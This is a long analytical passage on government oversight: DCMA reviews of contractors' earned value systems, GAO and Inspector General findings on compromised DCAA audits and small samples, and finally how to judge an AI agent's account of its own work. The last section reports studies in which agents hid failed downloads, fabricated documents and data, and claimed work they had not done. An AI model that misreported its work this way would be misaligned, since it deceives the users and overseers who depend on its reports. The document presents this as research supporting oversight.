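DCMA also runs automated tests on contractors' data. Humphreys & Associates' *Revitalizing Earned Value Management Systems (EVMS)* counts 60 standard tests, 10 conditional ones and 72 of low priority. A test might count work packages that have costs but no earned value, or tasks that the contractor marked as finished on a future date. According to DCMA's *Earned Value Management Systems*, a board considers changes to the tests every year.

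Interviews and automated tests miss different errors. Software can test every work package, but it can check only what the contractor recorded. If a manager claims 80 percent for work that is 60 percent done and enters 80 in every record, the records are consistent and the package passes. A reviewer who inspects the work could catch the overstatement, but has time for only a sample. Suppose managers have overstated progress on 5 percent of the packages and the reviewer picks 30 at random. The chance that none of the 30 is overstated is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. If only 1 percent are overstated, the chance is about 74 percent. A sample of this size can show whether people generally follow the procedure, but it could easily miss a few large packages whose problems put the whole contract in trouble.

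### Disapproval and withheld payments

The reviewers report to a contracting officer, who decides whether to approve the system. If the officer finds a material weakness, the contractor has 30 days to respond. If the officer's final decision still finds the weakness, the contractor has another 45 days to correct it or submit an acceptable plan for doing so.

The Department of Defense treats 16 of the old 32 guidelines as high-risk. The officer must disapprove a system with a material weakness in any of these, but has discretion when the weakness is in one of the other 16. The high-risk group includes the guidelines on measuring progress, forecasting the final cost and controlling retroactive changes, but not the one on identifying the management reserve. The February rule still uses the old numbers, although Revision E has renumbered the guidelines. Old guideline 27, on forecasts, is now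 23, and there is no longer a 28, 30 or 32.

After disapproving a system, the officer can withhold part of the contractor's payments on contracts subject to the Cost Accounting Standards. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* caps the withholding at 5 percent of the payments on each chosen contract for one deficient business system and 10 percent for several.

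The contractor gets the money back when it fixes the system, so it loses much less than 5 percent. Suppose the radar contractor bills $5 million a month and the officer withholds $250,000 of each payment for a year. If the government then returns the $3 million it has withheld, the contractor has lost about $105,000 in interest at 7 percent, on bills of $60 million. Withholding hurts more if the contractor is short of cash or if the officer applies it to several large contracts.

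When the contractor reports that it has corrected the weaknesses, the rule gives the officer 90 days to decide whether it has. If the officer misses the deadline, the withholding must fall by at least half until the officer decides. This protects contractors from slow officials, but it also means that when DCMA falls behind, the contractor gets some of its money based on its own report.

### What approval does and doesn't show

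The A-12 contractors had excellent reporting systems but still forecast a final cost well below what their own performance data implied. The forecast was a judgement. A system review checks whether a contractor has a disciplined method for making forecasts, but the contractor can have such a method and still ignore it when making that judgement.

Data from a deficient system can still be a useful warning. DCMA's monthly assessment *18 Jul 2007 F 35 MAR* (2007) records that Lockheed Martin's latest estimate for the F-35 fighter already projected cost growth. A month later, DCMA reviewed the company's aircraft plant in Fort Worth, Texas, and the plant failed more than half of the guidelines. The estimate was still right that costs would grow. By 2012 the whole program's expected cost had risen $117.2 billion, or 42 percent, above the 2007 baseline, according to GAO.

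The same system could also show improvements that meant little. Two months later, DCMA's *17 Sep 2007 F 35 MAR* (2007) noted that the program was about to get yet another master schedule. This would reset its schedule index to 1.0, the value for a program on schedule, without bringing any aircraft closer to completion. The plant's system kept its government approval for three more years.

Contractors rarely have a reason to invent an overrun, so an overseer should discount good news from a deficient system much more heavily than bad news. With an approved system, the overseer can worry less about clerical errors but still has to ask the previous two sections' questions about forecasts and baseline changes.

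### Fort Worth, 2007 to 2013

DCMA's reviewers spent two weeks at the plant in August 2007, looking mainly at the F-35, F-22 and F-16 programs, and concluded that it met only 13 of the 32 guidelines. DCMA's *20 Nov 2007 F 35 MAR* (2007) summarized the review as finding that Lockheed wasn't following the guidelines or applying them consistently. CorpWatch's *US* quotes the full report as calling the company's attempt "superficial at best".

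One of the failures was that Lockheed had used its management reserve to alter the reported numbers for performance and overruns, both its own and its subcontractors', according to *Pentagon* (2008), a release from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The reviewers also found that weak accounting had led Lockheed to overbill the government by about $267 million over five years for award fees it had wrongly paid to subcontractors. The overbilling had continued under an approved system until the review exposed it, and Lockheed repaid the money.

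The reserve was also running out. Late in 2007, Department officials replenished it by cutting test aircraft and test flights from the F-35 program, a move GAO called risky. These cuts kept the program within its current cost and schedule estimates.

In its report, DCMA urged the Department to write rules that would let it withhold 5 to 10 percent of payments from contractors that ignored the guidelines, according to ENN's *Pentagon faults Lockheed's tracking of big programs*. *EVMS Sword Hangs Over F-35* (2010) reports that the Department's acquisition chief, John Young, threatened to withhold $10 million from Lockheed and then found that he had no legal authority to do so. But the Department had withheld $27.9 million from Bell Helicopter, whose systems failed reviews for two years, so its powers may have varied by contract.

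Lockheed agreed to a corrective action plan, but the Fort Worth plant was slow to carry it out. DCMA found deficiencies while monitoring 11 Lockheed sites, and most of the other sites made good progress, according to Malenic. The Department told Congress that Fort Worth did not comply, but it left the plant's approval in place, Inside Defense reported. DCMA withdrew the approval in October 2010, more than three years after the review.

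Lockheed replied that the withdrawal did not reflect any new findings. The company presumably intended this as reassurance, but it also meant the old findings were still open. The government had no immediate way to impose a financial penalty for the withdrawal, because the withholding rule the Department had proposed that January was not yet in force.

One of the F-35 program's ten management objectives was to correct the system in 2012. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* lists it as one of two that the program did not meet. The Lexington Institute quotes GAO as calling compliance a long-standing issue that concerned every aircraft Lockheed built for the Department. DCMA restored the approval at the end of 2013, six years after the failed review. In Lockheed Martin's press release *Earned Value Management System Is Recertified* (2013), an official credited the company with changing how it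 thinks about managing work.

A press release is weak evidence of a changed culture, but there is better evidence of a change in method. Lockheed Martin's *DCMA EVMS System Health Assessment Pilot* (2015) describes a trial in which the company and DCMA each calculated the same measures of the system's health and compared their results. The trial was to start on site and move to remote monitoring, which would let DCMA notice a decline before the next big review if the decline showed up in the data.

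It is hard to say whether the repaired system gave the Department better forecasts. The Department finished the original F-35 development program in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). But much of that delay predates the repair. By 2012, the Department had already delayed full-rate production by six years.

### How well DCMA follows up

DCMA's reviewers at Fort Worth found the problems and described them bluntly, but the agency took three years to withdraw the approval that those findings contradicted. Until then, a buyer who checked only whether the system was approved would have been misled. An overseer should therefore ask for the open corrective action requests and their dates as well as the approval letter.

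Inspector General reports on the F-35 add a little evidence, although they cover manufacturing quality, not earned value. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Inspector General Cites Deficiencies in F-35 Management* reports that in 2013 the Inspector General faulted Lockheed, the program office and DCMA's quality-assurance oversight of the F-35's contractors. The program office replied that it had already dealt with 269 of the 363 findings. In a separate report, the DoD Inspector General told F-35 officials to work with DCMA on an effective process for finding the root causes of problems and correcting them. This resembles the weakness at Fort Worth, where findings were easier to produce than corrections. These reports don't show how reliably DCMA's earned value specialists do their own work, which would take an audit that repeated a sample of their reviews.

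### Are system reviews worth it?

The best argument for reviewing the reporting system is that a large project has too many work packages for anyone to inspect them all every month. A reviewer who corrects a bad procedure corrects all the figures that depend on it. If a plant takes credit for parts on delivery but records their cost only when the bill arrives, every contract at the plant that uses bought parts will look better than it is. An auditor checking reports would have to find and reverse the error each month, whereas DCMA can find it once and make the contractor change the procedure. An orderly baseline also lets analysts see an overrun, as analysts did on the A-12.

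The usual complaint is that reviews reward paperwork. Humphreys & Associates writes that many people see earned value as a check-the-box exercise, and that contractors make their data excessively detailed to look compliant. The firm sells advice on these systems, so it has an interest in persuading contractors to overhaul them. But the Department has accepted part of the complaint. Its earlier *DoD EVMS Interpretation Guide* listed reducing the burden on contractors as its first strategy.

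Paperwork can also make the numbers less accurate. A manager whose packages fail an automated test can fix the underlying problem or, more quickly, adjust the entries until they pass. If DCMA counts passes, it can't easily tell which she did. The argument for the tests is that consistent records are harder to falsify than messy ones, because a false entry has to match the schedule, the time sheets and the change log. The same test can encourage managers to adjust entries and also make false entries harder to hide, so DCMA should keep the tests that catch real problems and drop the rest.

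The agency has started to do this. A DCMA presentation describes comparing test results with past corrective action requests to see which tests are associated with real deficiencies. This is sensible, but it checks the tests against reviewers' findings, not final costs. A test could predict reviewers' objections perfectly and still be unrelated to whether forecasts come true.

No published study seems to show that compliant systems produce better forecasts. The Department could probably do one, since it keeps a central repository of contractors' earned value reports as well as DCMA's record of deficiencies. Researchers could compare the forecasts made when contracts were 20 percent complete with the final costs, and see whether the errors were smaller where DCMA had found fewer deficiencies. They would have to account for DCMA looking harder at programs already in trouble, which would make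 bad systems seem to cause overruns that had other causes. Until someone does this, the case for reviews rests on the reasonable belief that better records help, and on examples like Fort Worth.

### Fewer systems to review

Recent changes will leave more contracts outside these reviews. *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2026 defense act's exemption for nontraditional contractors also covers the earned value clause. The White House order that makes fixed prices the default will move some other work to fixed-price contracts, where the Department discourages earned value. Development of major systems, where the reports are most useful, should be less affected because the order's approval rule doesn't cover it.

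JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* predicts a further large reduction because the same act raised the cost at which a weapon counts as a major system, to $275 million for research and development or $1.3 billion in total. The prediction may overstate the effect at the Department, whose own rule depends on the type and value of each contract.

Contractors at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons plants, now carry out their own assessments, while the agency uses a checklist, data samples and interviews. The agency requires a certification review only for projects above $300 million.

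The government has relaxed the rules before and regretted it. When POGO asked in 2008 why so many contractors had let their systems decline, James Finley, a senior acquisition official, called it "an unintended consequence of 1990s acquisition reform". His department was by then tightening the rules again, so he had reason to blame earlier policy, but the failures at Fort Worth, Bell and General Dynamics fit his account.

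A program office can make up for part of the lost review by checking the numbers directly. Suppose it picks ten work packages at random each month, goes to see the work and compares it with the credit claimed. If managers overstate 5 percent of packages, the chance of picking none of them in a year is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2 percent. The checks take a few days a month and require someone who can recognize half-finished work. Unlike DCMA's approval of the system, they test the current month's figures.

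## Checking whether the auditor is independent

A program office can inspect half-finished work itself, but it usually can't examine the contractor's books. It depends on DCAA's auditors, who have access to the books, to check prices and costs. The office therefore needs to know whether the auditors tested enough to justify their opinion, and whether anyone with a stake in the result influenced that opinion.

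Government auditing standards require auditors to be independent, both in fact and in appearance. Auditors must also keep working papers that record what they tested and found, so that an experienced outsider could reach the same conclusion. In 2008 and 2009, the Government Accountability Office reported that many Defense Contract Audit Agency audits met neither requirement.

### The 2008 investigation

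The investigation began with complaints to a fraud hotline. DCAA auditors in California said supervisors had dropped findings and changed opinions without evidence, and that some audits involved too little work to support any opinion. GAO interviewed more than 50 people and examined the working papers for 14 audits at two offices. During the investigation, a DCAA employee reported problems with audits of price proposals at a third office.

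The working papers did not adequately support the final opinion in any of the 14 audits. GAO did not redo the audits, so some of the opinions may still have been right. DCAA later redid four of the audits. Three of the new audits found significant deficiencies where the original had found none, and the fourth confirmed the original opinion.

At the third office, two supervisors had signed 62 reports on proposals worth more than $6.4 billion. They admitted they generally didn't review the final working papers until after the reports had gone out. Some of the auditors were trainees who had joined DCAA only months before.

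DCAA replied that these cases were a tiny part of the more than 2,800 assignments the three offices had completed in three years. It acknowledged that several audits lacked evidence but said that many of the dropped findings did too. It said it had no sign that supervisors had removed them "willfully", and it rejected GAO's conclusion that managers had intimidated staff.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Defense Contract Audit Agency Audit Work Deficiencies and Abusive Work Environment* (2009) gives some support to both sides. Investigators interviewed 68 people at the first two offices, nearly everyone who worked there. Twelve said a supervisor had changed their results or told them to do so, often because the evidence was weak or the problem was small, which can be a proper reason. Only one had been told to withhold information from investigators. But 32 felt pressure from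 unreasonable performance measures. Most of the staff, then, did not describe a general practice of suppressing findings, although many described rushed work.

### The advance agreement

One of the 14 audits concerned an aerospace company that was among the five largest defense contractors. DCAA had criticized its estimates of labor hours in 2000 and 2001, and DCMA had lowered its rating of the company's estimating system from satisfactory to marginal. The company adopted a plan to fix the problems, and DCAA had to find out whether it had worked.

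Auditors would normally wait until the company had finished several proposals, then choose some at random to examine. In March 2002 DCAA's manager at the site agreed to different terms, which DCAA set out in a letter to the company. The company would know in advance which estimates the auditors would examine. The auditors would review each one at three stages and tell the company what to correct, and DCAA would base its opinion on the corrected versions. DCAA needed to know whether the company could produce good estimates on its own, but an audit like this can show only that it produces them with an auditor's help.

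Even with the help, the company's estimates still broke the rules after two rounds of review, and the auditors identified a risk of $11 million in unsupported labor charges. At a meeting in September, the head of the company's estimating system said he would take an unfavorable opinion to the highest possible level of the government. In their October draft, the auditors nonetheless rated the system "inadequate in part", the middle of the three grades DCAA then used.

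In November DCAA promoted the audit's supervisor and moved him to other work, although he had asked to finish this audit first. In January the site manager told the senior auditor to change the working papers to support an "adequate" opinion. When he refused, she threatened him with personnel action. An Air Force official who knew of the threat advised him not to lose his job over the disagreement, and he made the changes. A new supervisor issued the "adequate" opinion in February 2003, although most of the working papers still didn't match it.

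DCAA denies there was an advance agreement, but the letter makes this denial hard to accept. It also says that the original auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for their draft opinion. GAO thought they had, and the Inspector General had reached the same view in 2007.

GAO and the Inspector General disagree about who compromised the audit. GAO concluded that the contractor and the Department's buyers had improperly influenced it. The Inspector General considered the company's threat a common reaction and found no evidence that it had affected the result. The Inspector General thought DCAA had impaired its own independence by helping to correct the company's draft estimates and then auditing them. The order of events fits GAO's account, but the site manager may have had her own reason. According to the senior auditor, the site manager didn't want the report to contradict DCAA's recent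 opinions on the company's proposals. The site manager later took charge of the second office, where ten of GAO's 13 cases arose.

### A billing audit changes hands

The other case concerned a smaller company that made military displays and satellite communications equipment. DCAA was checking whether the company's billing system could be trusted to produce correct invoices. DCAA's audit opinion changed twice in less than three months.

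| Date in 2005 | Opinion | Significant deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| June 23, first draft | Inadequate | 6 |
| August 22, second draft | Inadequate in part | 3 |
| September 15, final report | Adequate | 0 |

The first auditor had found that the company billed $246,000 more than its contracts allowed. She also suspected that it had billed $3.5 million for subcontractors' work without paying the subcontractors on time. In July DCAA transferred her to Europe. Her acting supervisor was too busy to review the working papers, so another supervisor took over and brought in a second auditor.

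The new supervisor first approved the working papers behind four of the six deficiencies, including both overbillings. Over the next two months, she and the second auditor removed all six. GAO found no recorded reason for the last change, from "inadequate in part" to "adequate". The supervisor later said that the $246,000 was insignificant and that the company had found and repaid it. But the working papers showed that the government had found at least two of the overbillings.

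The day after the final report, DCAA allowed the company to send its invoices straight to the paying office without prior review. The Inspector General recommended in January 2007 that DCAA withdraw the report. DCAA refused until May 2008, when a regional review concluded that the $3.5 million finding came from a flawed procedure. Both auditors had used the wrong company report for their tests.

DCAA's later explanation is a good reason to doubt the $3.5 million, and GAO agreed that the first auditor hadn't proved it. But the flaw in her test doesn't justify the clean opinion. If a test uses the wrong records, the auditor has to repeat it with the right ones. Nobody repeated this one, or even asked the first auditor in Europe what her evidence was. The flaw also doesn't affect the $246,000.

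DCAA let the company keep its billing privilege in 2008 because later checks of paid invoices had found no problems. It withdrew the privilege in January 2009 after finding new deficiencies, and in May 2009 it reported that the company's accounting system was inadequate, according to the Inspector General. These later findings are only weak evidence about the original audit, since the company had installed a new accounting system in May 2008.

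### The 2009 study

GAO followed the investigation with a broader study of 69 assignments at seven offices across all five DCAA regions. It found serious deficiencies in 65 assignments and lesser ones in the other four. Thirty-seven of the assignments were audits of contractors' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in estimates, accounts and bills. In 33 of these audits, the auditors had not tested enough to support their conclusions. DCAA withdrew 80 reports in response to the investigation and the study.

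One of the wasted audits concerned a research center that received $1.5 billion a year in federal money. GAO found that DCAA had spent 530 hours auditing the center's billing system and reported that its controls were adequate. The center had no billing system and instead drew its money from a line of credit. DCAA could have relied on its earlier audit of the center's cash management.

These rates don't describe DCAA as a whole, because GAO's sample was small and not random. GAO deliberately chose offices that gave mostly clean opinions, since officials rely on those opinions for years. Each of the seven had given an "adequate" opinion in at least 89 percent of its control audits in fiscal 2006. An office may have such a record because its contractors are good or because its auditors are lenient, so selecting on it will tend to pick out lenient auditors. The sample does show that the failures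 were not confined to California. The 80 withdrawals also matter more than their number suggests, because auditors had used those reports to plan hundreds of other audits.

### What a test of five invoices can show

In the billing audits, auditors often tested only two, three or five transactions. If 10 percent of a contractor's invoices are wrong, an auditor who picks five at random has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of picking only correct ones. A federal audit manual gives 45 as the minimum sample for this kind of test, and with 45 invoices the chance falls to under 1 percent (0.9⁴⁵).

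| Invoices tested | Chance of missing every error if 10% are wrong | Chance if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 12 | 28% | 89% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 64% |

The total number of invoices hardly affects how much auditors can learn from a sample, unless the total is small. At a part of one of the five largest contractors, auditors tested 12 of about 22,000 transactions. Twelve was too few whatever its share of the total, and they would have learned almost exactly as much by testing 12 out of 2,000.

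Even a sample of 45 would probably miss errors that affect only 1 percent of invoices. This may be acceptable if the errors are small, but if one bad invoice could cost millions, the auditor should check all the largest ones and sample the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the auditor recognizes errors. Both assumptions failed in some audits. GAO describes an audit that based its opinion of a billing system on four invoices, all from the same day. If a company's mistakes occur mostly at the end of the month, four invoices from the tenth will not reveal them. And 20 of the 22 billing audits included no test for duplicate invoices. In such an audit, an auditor could check the sums on every invoice and still not notice that the company had billed twice for the same work.

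### How auditors lose their independence

DCAA's targets could produce these results without bribery because they rewarded quantity. The agency measured productivity by contract dollars audited per hour, so a quick audit of a large contract looked better than a thorough one. In fiscal 2008, about 3,600 auditors carried out 30,352 audits. If each auditor worked 1,700 hours a year, that allowed an average of about 200 hours per audit, including audits of the largest companies' accounting systems.

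Audits that no contracting officer had requested often waited until late in the year. The second California office issued 92 percent of its fiscal 2005 reports on control audits in the last two weeks of that fiscal year. An auditor who found a problem in mid-September could report it without enough evidence, drop it, or do more work and miss the deadline. One auditor asked for more hours to examine a company that the Army was already investigating for fraud. According to GAO, DCAA lowered the auditor's performance rating for doing too much testing and exceeding the budget.

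Deadlines don't explain all of the poor audits. The Inspector General examined the 18 pricing audits that trainees had worked on at the third office and found that 17 failed to meet professional standards. But the office had finished only seven of them within the usual 30 days, and the failures did not seem directly related to the time allowed. Poor supervision, which a longer deadline wouldn't have fixed, may have mattered more.

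Auditors can also become too close to the contractor. DCAA has offices at the plants of the largest firms, where an auditor may see the same managers every day for years. One auditor skipped tests of a new billing system because "the contractor would not appreciate it". At another large contractor, auditors helped write billing policies and then gave the system an "adequate" opinion. Advice like this may improve the system, but it makes the auditor partly responsible for the result, and a later auditor who finds fault with the policies has to criticize a colleague's work.

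Contracting officers are supposed to want a tough audit because it helps them bargain, but they also want to sign the contract. In 2006 the Air Force was negotiating with the same aerospace company for rocket launch support. The Air Force's lawyers had said it couldn't proceed if DCAA gave an adverse opinion on the company's proposal. The auditors drafted one, partly because the company hadn't supplied some of the cost information they requested. They said a regional manager then ordered them to soften it to "inadequate in part". DCAA disputes this. The Air Force later agreed to a $967.8 million contract.

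In this case the Inspector General agreed with GAO that the company and the buyers had improperly influenced the audit. The flawed audit may have allowed the company to recover $271 million that the government shouldn't have paid, some of it possibly for losses on earlier work. The Air Force suspended the payments after paying about $101 million.

DCAA also saved itself work by giving a clean opinion. A supervisor could sign an "adequate" report if the office's manager allowed it, but the manager had to sign any other kind. A deficiency required a follow-up audit within six months. If a billing system was adequate, DCAA no longer had to review the company's invoices before payment. GAO wanted different staff to decide whether the system was adequate and whether the company could skip this review. The Department refused, saying that supervisors' reviews were a sufficient safeguard. But within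 little more than a year of the 2008 report, DCAA withdrew permission to skip the review from over 200 contractors, which suggests that it had been granting it too easily.

Auditors test less after a clean opinion, so one bad audit can also weaken the next. Suppose the next auditor tests five invoices instead of 45. If 10 percent of invoices are wrong, the chance of missing every error rises from under 1 percent to 59 percent. The next auditor may then also find nothing, and the two opinions will seem to confirm each other, even though the first opinion is the only reason the second sample was so small.

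### Who checked the auditors

DCAA's own quality reviewers should have caught these failures. They examined 11 pricing audits at the third office and found 28 systemic deficiencies in nine of them. DCAA described the result as 93 percent compliance because 93 percent of the answers to more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions were favorable. A score like this gives a minor question as much weight as a major one. An audit in which nobody had tested anything could lose only one point for that if its headings, dates and references were right.

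The reviewers weren't always good judges of audit quality. On an audit of a contractor in Iraq, a supervisor told the lead auditor to copy a former supervisor's signature onto new working papers, to make it look as though the former supervisor had approved them. DCAA later promoted the supervisor who gave this instruction, making them quality assurance manager for its western region.

The Inspector General then checked DCAA's quality system from outside and gave it a clean opinion in May 2007. Four months earlier, the same office had recommended that DCAA withdraw three of the California reports. The Inspector General's own review had also found significant failures, and 39 of the 80 reports that DCAA later withdrew came from the year the review covered. Without this other evidence, three bad reports among tens of thousands wouldn't justify failing an agency. When GAO asked the Inspector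 General to consider withdrawing the opinion, the office replied that it would "expire" in August 2009. GAO pointed out that an opinion about 2006 can't expire, because it describes a period already over.

An outside reviewer can therefore make the same mistake as the people under review. The useful part of the Inspector General's report was its list of failed audits, which anyone who read only the overall opinion would have missed.

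### Reform, delay and the backlog

Soon after the 2008 investigation, DCAA dropped 18 productivity measures, stopped joining teams that reviewed contractors' drafts, and required office managers to sign all audit reports. It also required auditors and supervisors who couldn't agree on a finding to take the dispute to higher managers, and both the original working papers and the reasons for any change had to stay on file. Those records would have made the billing case much easier to investigate.

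Some of the new measures created new problems. One goal was for 45 percent of reports to contain findings, as a sign that the audits were worth doing. This corrects the habit of passing everyone, but it gives an auditor reviewing an honest contractor a reason to find something wrong. DCAA also abolished the grade "inadequate in part", so a company with one limited weakness would get the same grade as one whose whole system was unreliable. GAO thought this was unfair to contractors. The change could also make auditors more reluctant to report a modest problem.

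More thorough audits took longer, and DCAA did not have the staff to do as many. It employed almost 6,000 auditors in 1989 and about 3,500 in 2007. GAO urged it to decide which audits mattered most and how many it could do well. The Department replied that DCAA already planned its work based on risk, but agreed to reassess which audits its customers needed.

DCAA's output fell from more than 22,000 reports a year to fewer than 10,000 by 2011. It audited price proposals first, because negotiators were waiting for the results, and postponed audits of past spending. By 2011, more than 20,000 of contractors' annual cost claims were waiting for an audit. GAO found in 2017 that these audits took more than two years on average after DCAA received an adequate claim, and that most of that time was spent waiting for an auditor to start.

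Even a thorough audit can arrive too late to be useful. During the delay, employees who could explain a charge leave, records go missing, and the government's six-year deadline for making a claim gets closer. Delay also hurts contractors, because the government can't settle their final costs and close the contracts.

DCAA reduced the backlog partly by auditing only a sample of the smaller, low-risk claims. At the end of 2017 Congress set a one-year deadline for these audits and let the Department hire private firms to do some of them. DCAA reported in 2018 that it had eliminated the backlog. Because it didn't fully audit every claim, we can't infer much from this about how carefully auditors examined the old ones. But choosing which claims to audit was more sensible than DCAA's earlier practice of issuing opinions on everything and testing very little.

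### Would a more independent agency help?

GAO also suggested giving DCAA some of the legal protections that inspectors general have. The government would have to notify Congress before removing the director. DCAA would have its own lawyers, publish its audit results, and be able to take statements from contractors' staff. Congress would also see DCAA's budget separately. If the other reforms failed, Congress could make the agency answer to the Deputy Secretary of Defense or replace it with an independent contract auditor for the whole government.

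The Department opposed these ideas, and Congress did not adopt the larger ones. Congress later required DCAA to send it an annual report, which makes the agency's work more visible, but DCAA still answers to the Department's comptroller.

The protections would have helped most in the rocket case, where senior buyers wanted a favorable opinion on a large contract. A director who had separate legal advice and was harder to remove could have supported the auditors more easily. The protections would have helped less in the billing case, where the opinion changed inside one DCAA office at the end of the fiscal year and GAO found no evidence that the contractor or a buyer had asked for the change. Even an agency independent of the Department can set targets that make its own auditors careless, so GAO was right to put management reforms first and treat a new structure as a later option.

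### What the savings figures measure

DCAA now publishes its results in dollars, including $10 billion in objections to price proposals in 2025. To show what taxpayers get for the cost of the audits, it tracks net savings and the share of objections sustained, meaning the contracting officer upholds them when settling with the contractor.

Savings on price proposals are partly estimates, because nobody knows what the government would have paid without the audit. Suppose a contractor proposes $100 million, the auditor objects to $10 million of it, and the two sides settle on $93 million. The officer might overstate the savings by crediting the audit with the whole $7 million, since the contractor may have added $3 million that it expected to negotiate down, and the government's engineers may have argued for the same cuts as the auditor. If the two sides agreed only on a total, the officer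 has to judge how much of the reduction came from each objection. Money that a contractor repays for an old overcharge is easier to count.

The sustained rate is no better as a measure of quality. Two auditors might examine similar proposals. The first objects to $10 million and the officer sustains $9 million, a rate of 90 percent. The second objects to $30 million and the officer sustains $18 million, a rate of only 60 percent but twice the savings. An auditor can raise the rate by making only the safest objections. The rate also depends on the officer, who may give up a sound objection to get a contract signed.

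Neither the savings figure nor the sustained rate includes errors the auditors missed. The audit with four invoices from one day questioned no costs, so it couldn't have lowered DCAA's sustained rate even if it missed many errors. Large savings don't show that auditors are independent either, since auditors could be strict with one contractor and lenient with another. When GAO examined the new measures in 2009, DCAA was tracking savings and sustained rates for information only, without setting targets. That was wise, because a target would have given auditors a reason to choose the cases that produce the best numbers.

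To measure audit quality, outside auditors would have to pick completed audits at random, including the clean ones, and repeat some of the tests. An official who needs to rely on one audit can more quickly ask how many items the auditors tested, how they chose them, and whether they had helped the contractor prepare any of them. The official should also ask for earlier drafts of the opinion and the reason for each change. If the auditor who wrote the first draft has since moved to another office, the official should also call that auditor.

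## Judging an AI agent's account of its own work

An official who doubts a contractor's figures can call the auditor who checked them, but someone who gives a task to an AI agent usually has no auditor.

### The summary, the answers, the reasoning and the log

Suppose a company asks an agent to download a market report, analyze it and write a memo. The system the agent runs on keeps an action log of every search, opened file and error message. At the end, the agent writes a summary for the user, and it writes an answer if the user asks whether it skipped anything. Many models also write out their reasoning between steps, which researchers call a chain of thought.

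An AI agent's summary of its work, its answers to questions and its written reasoning are all self-reports. The agent chooses what to include in the summary, but a user's question can make it address something it left out. The reasoning may be more candid, because the agent writes it during the work, mainly to help it finish the task. But an agent can also act without writing any reasoning about the action. The log records a failed download whatever the agent wrote about it, though it can't show why the agent took a step or whether the step was allowed.

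Users often see only the summary, partly because logs are so long. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents write research papers in *Into the Unknown*, and the median run of one model, Kimi K3, took 4,409 recorded steps. Reading them all would use up the time the user hoped to save. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that an agent's report also reaches people who never see the code or logs behind it. Even experts may not have access to an agent's reasoning. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for their 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

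### Broken tools and missing files

The simplest way to test an agent's summary of its work is to give the agent a task it can't complete and see whether it says so. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 such tasks in fields like medicine, law and economics. They disabled a tool, supplied a useless file or asked for a document that didn't exist, and they never asked the agents to deceive anyone.

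A report counted as deceptive if it made the task look successful when the agent's steps had failed. A guess or made-up example did not count if the agent disclosed it. GPT-5 was one of the 11 models, and a separate copy of it judged the responses. The table shows how often agents hid the failure.

| What was wrong | Average | Range across models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% | 62.5% |
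| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% | 75% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | 53.6% | 2.5–90% | 42.5% |
| There was no tool for downloading the document | 72.1% | 30–97.5% | 72.5% |
| The document didn't exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% | 0% |

The rates move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 tasks of each kind. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. When the document didn't exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45 percent of cases. Some then analyzed it as if it were real.

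GPT-5 often wrote a substitute document too, but labeled it as synthetic. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less deceptive, and Guo and colleagues think this explains its perfect score when the document didn't exist. If so, the training carried over poorly to a very similar problem, because almost three quarters of the time GPT-5 hid the fact that the download tool was missing.

The researchers also tried several changes on three of the more deceptive models. Removing the fixed answer format that many tasks required, such as a choice between options, cut the share of hidden failures from 87.5–95 percent to 47.5–72.5 percent. A format that leaves no way to report a failure seems to encourage guessing. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also reduced the rates, from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. When asked only to download the file, with no analysis to follow, the agents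 admitted failure somewhat more often but were no less likely to fabricate the file.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (ICML 2026) added a test in which agents had a tool for reporting failure. When their reading tool was broken, hidden failures fell from 92.5 to 25 percent, but when their download tool was missing, hidden failures fell only from 97.5 to 87.5 percent. Giving an agent an easy way to admit failure is therefore worthwhile, but an overseer can't assume that the agent will use it.

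### Papers written by research agents

These tasks were short, and the models were from 2025. Lee and colleagues tested newer models on much longer work. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 open problems that followed from their own papers. Nine agents then wrote a paper on each, with the original data and code and no time limit. The instructions required every number in the paper to match an entry in the agents' logs.

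Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. The newest models made such false claims much less often. GPT-6 Astra made them in one of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 in two and GPT-5.6 Sol in four. Each of the other six models made them in between nine and 12 papers.

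GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason to be careful with its own good score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra had passed six, but both put OpenAI's models well ahead of the other developers' as a group. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the pass rate. The check was also strict, since one false statement was enough to fail a paper.

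Several other studies from 2026 describe agents inventing data. In *PRBench (2026)*, agents tried to reproduce physics papers. When their simulations crashed or ran too slowly, some wrote made-up or roughly approximated values to output files in the required format. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch (2026)*, an agent was combining the results of published experiments when a web tool reported that one paper's numbers were in images it couldn't read. The agent assumed a baseline, worked out the missing averages from it, and reported precise effect sizes and confidence intervals. It partly disclosed this by calling the step a "reconstruction".

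The examples in *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) come from agents built for working earth scientists, not from a test designed to make agents misbehave. After a failed download, agents put random numbers into variables that looked like climate-model output. In one literature review, seven of the 21 references appeared in none of the agent's search results. The developers have since banned such substitutions and now require a tool to report the failure when it can't reach its data.

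### Error, optimism or misstatement

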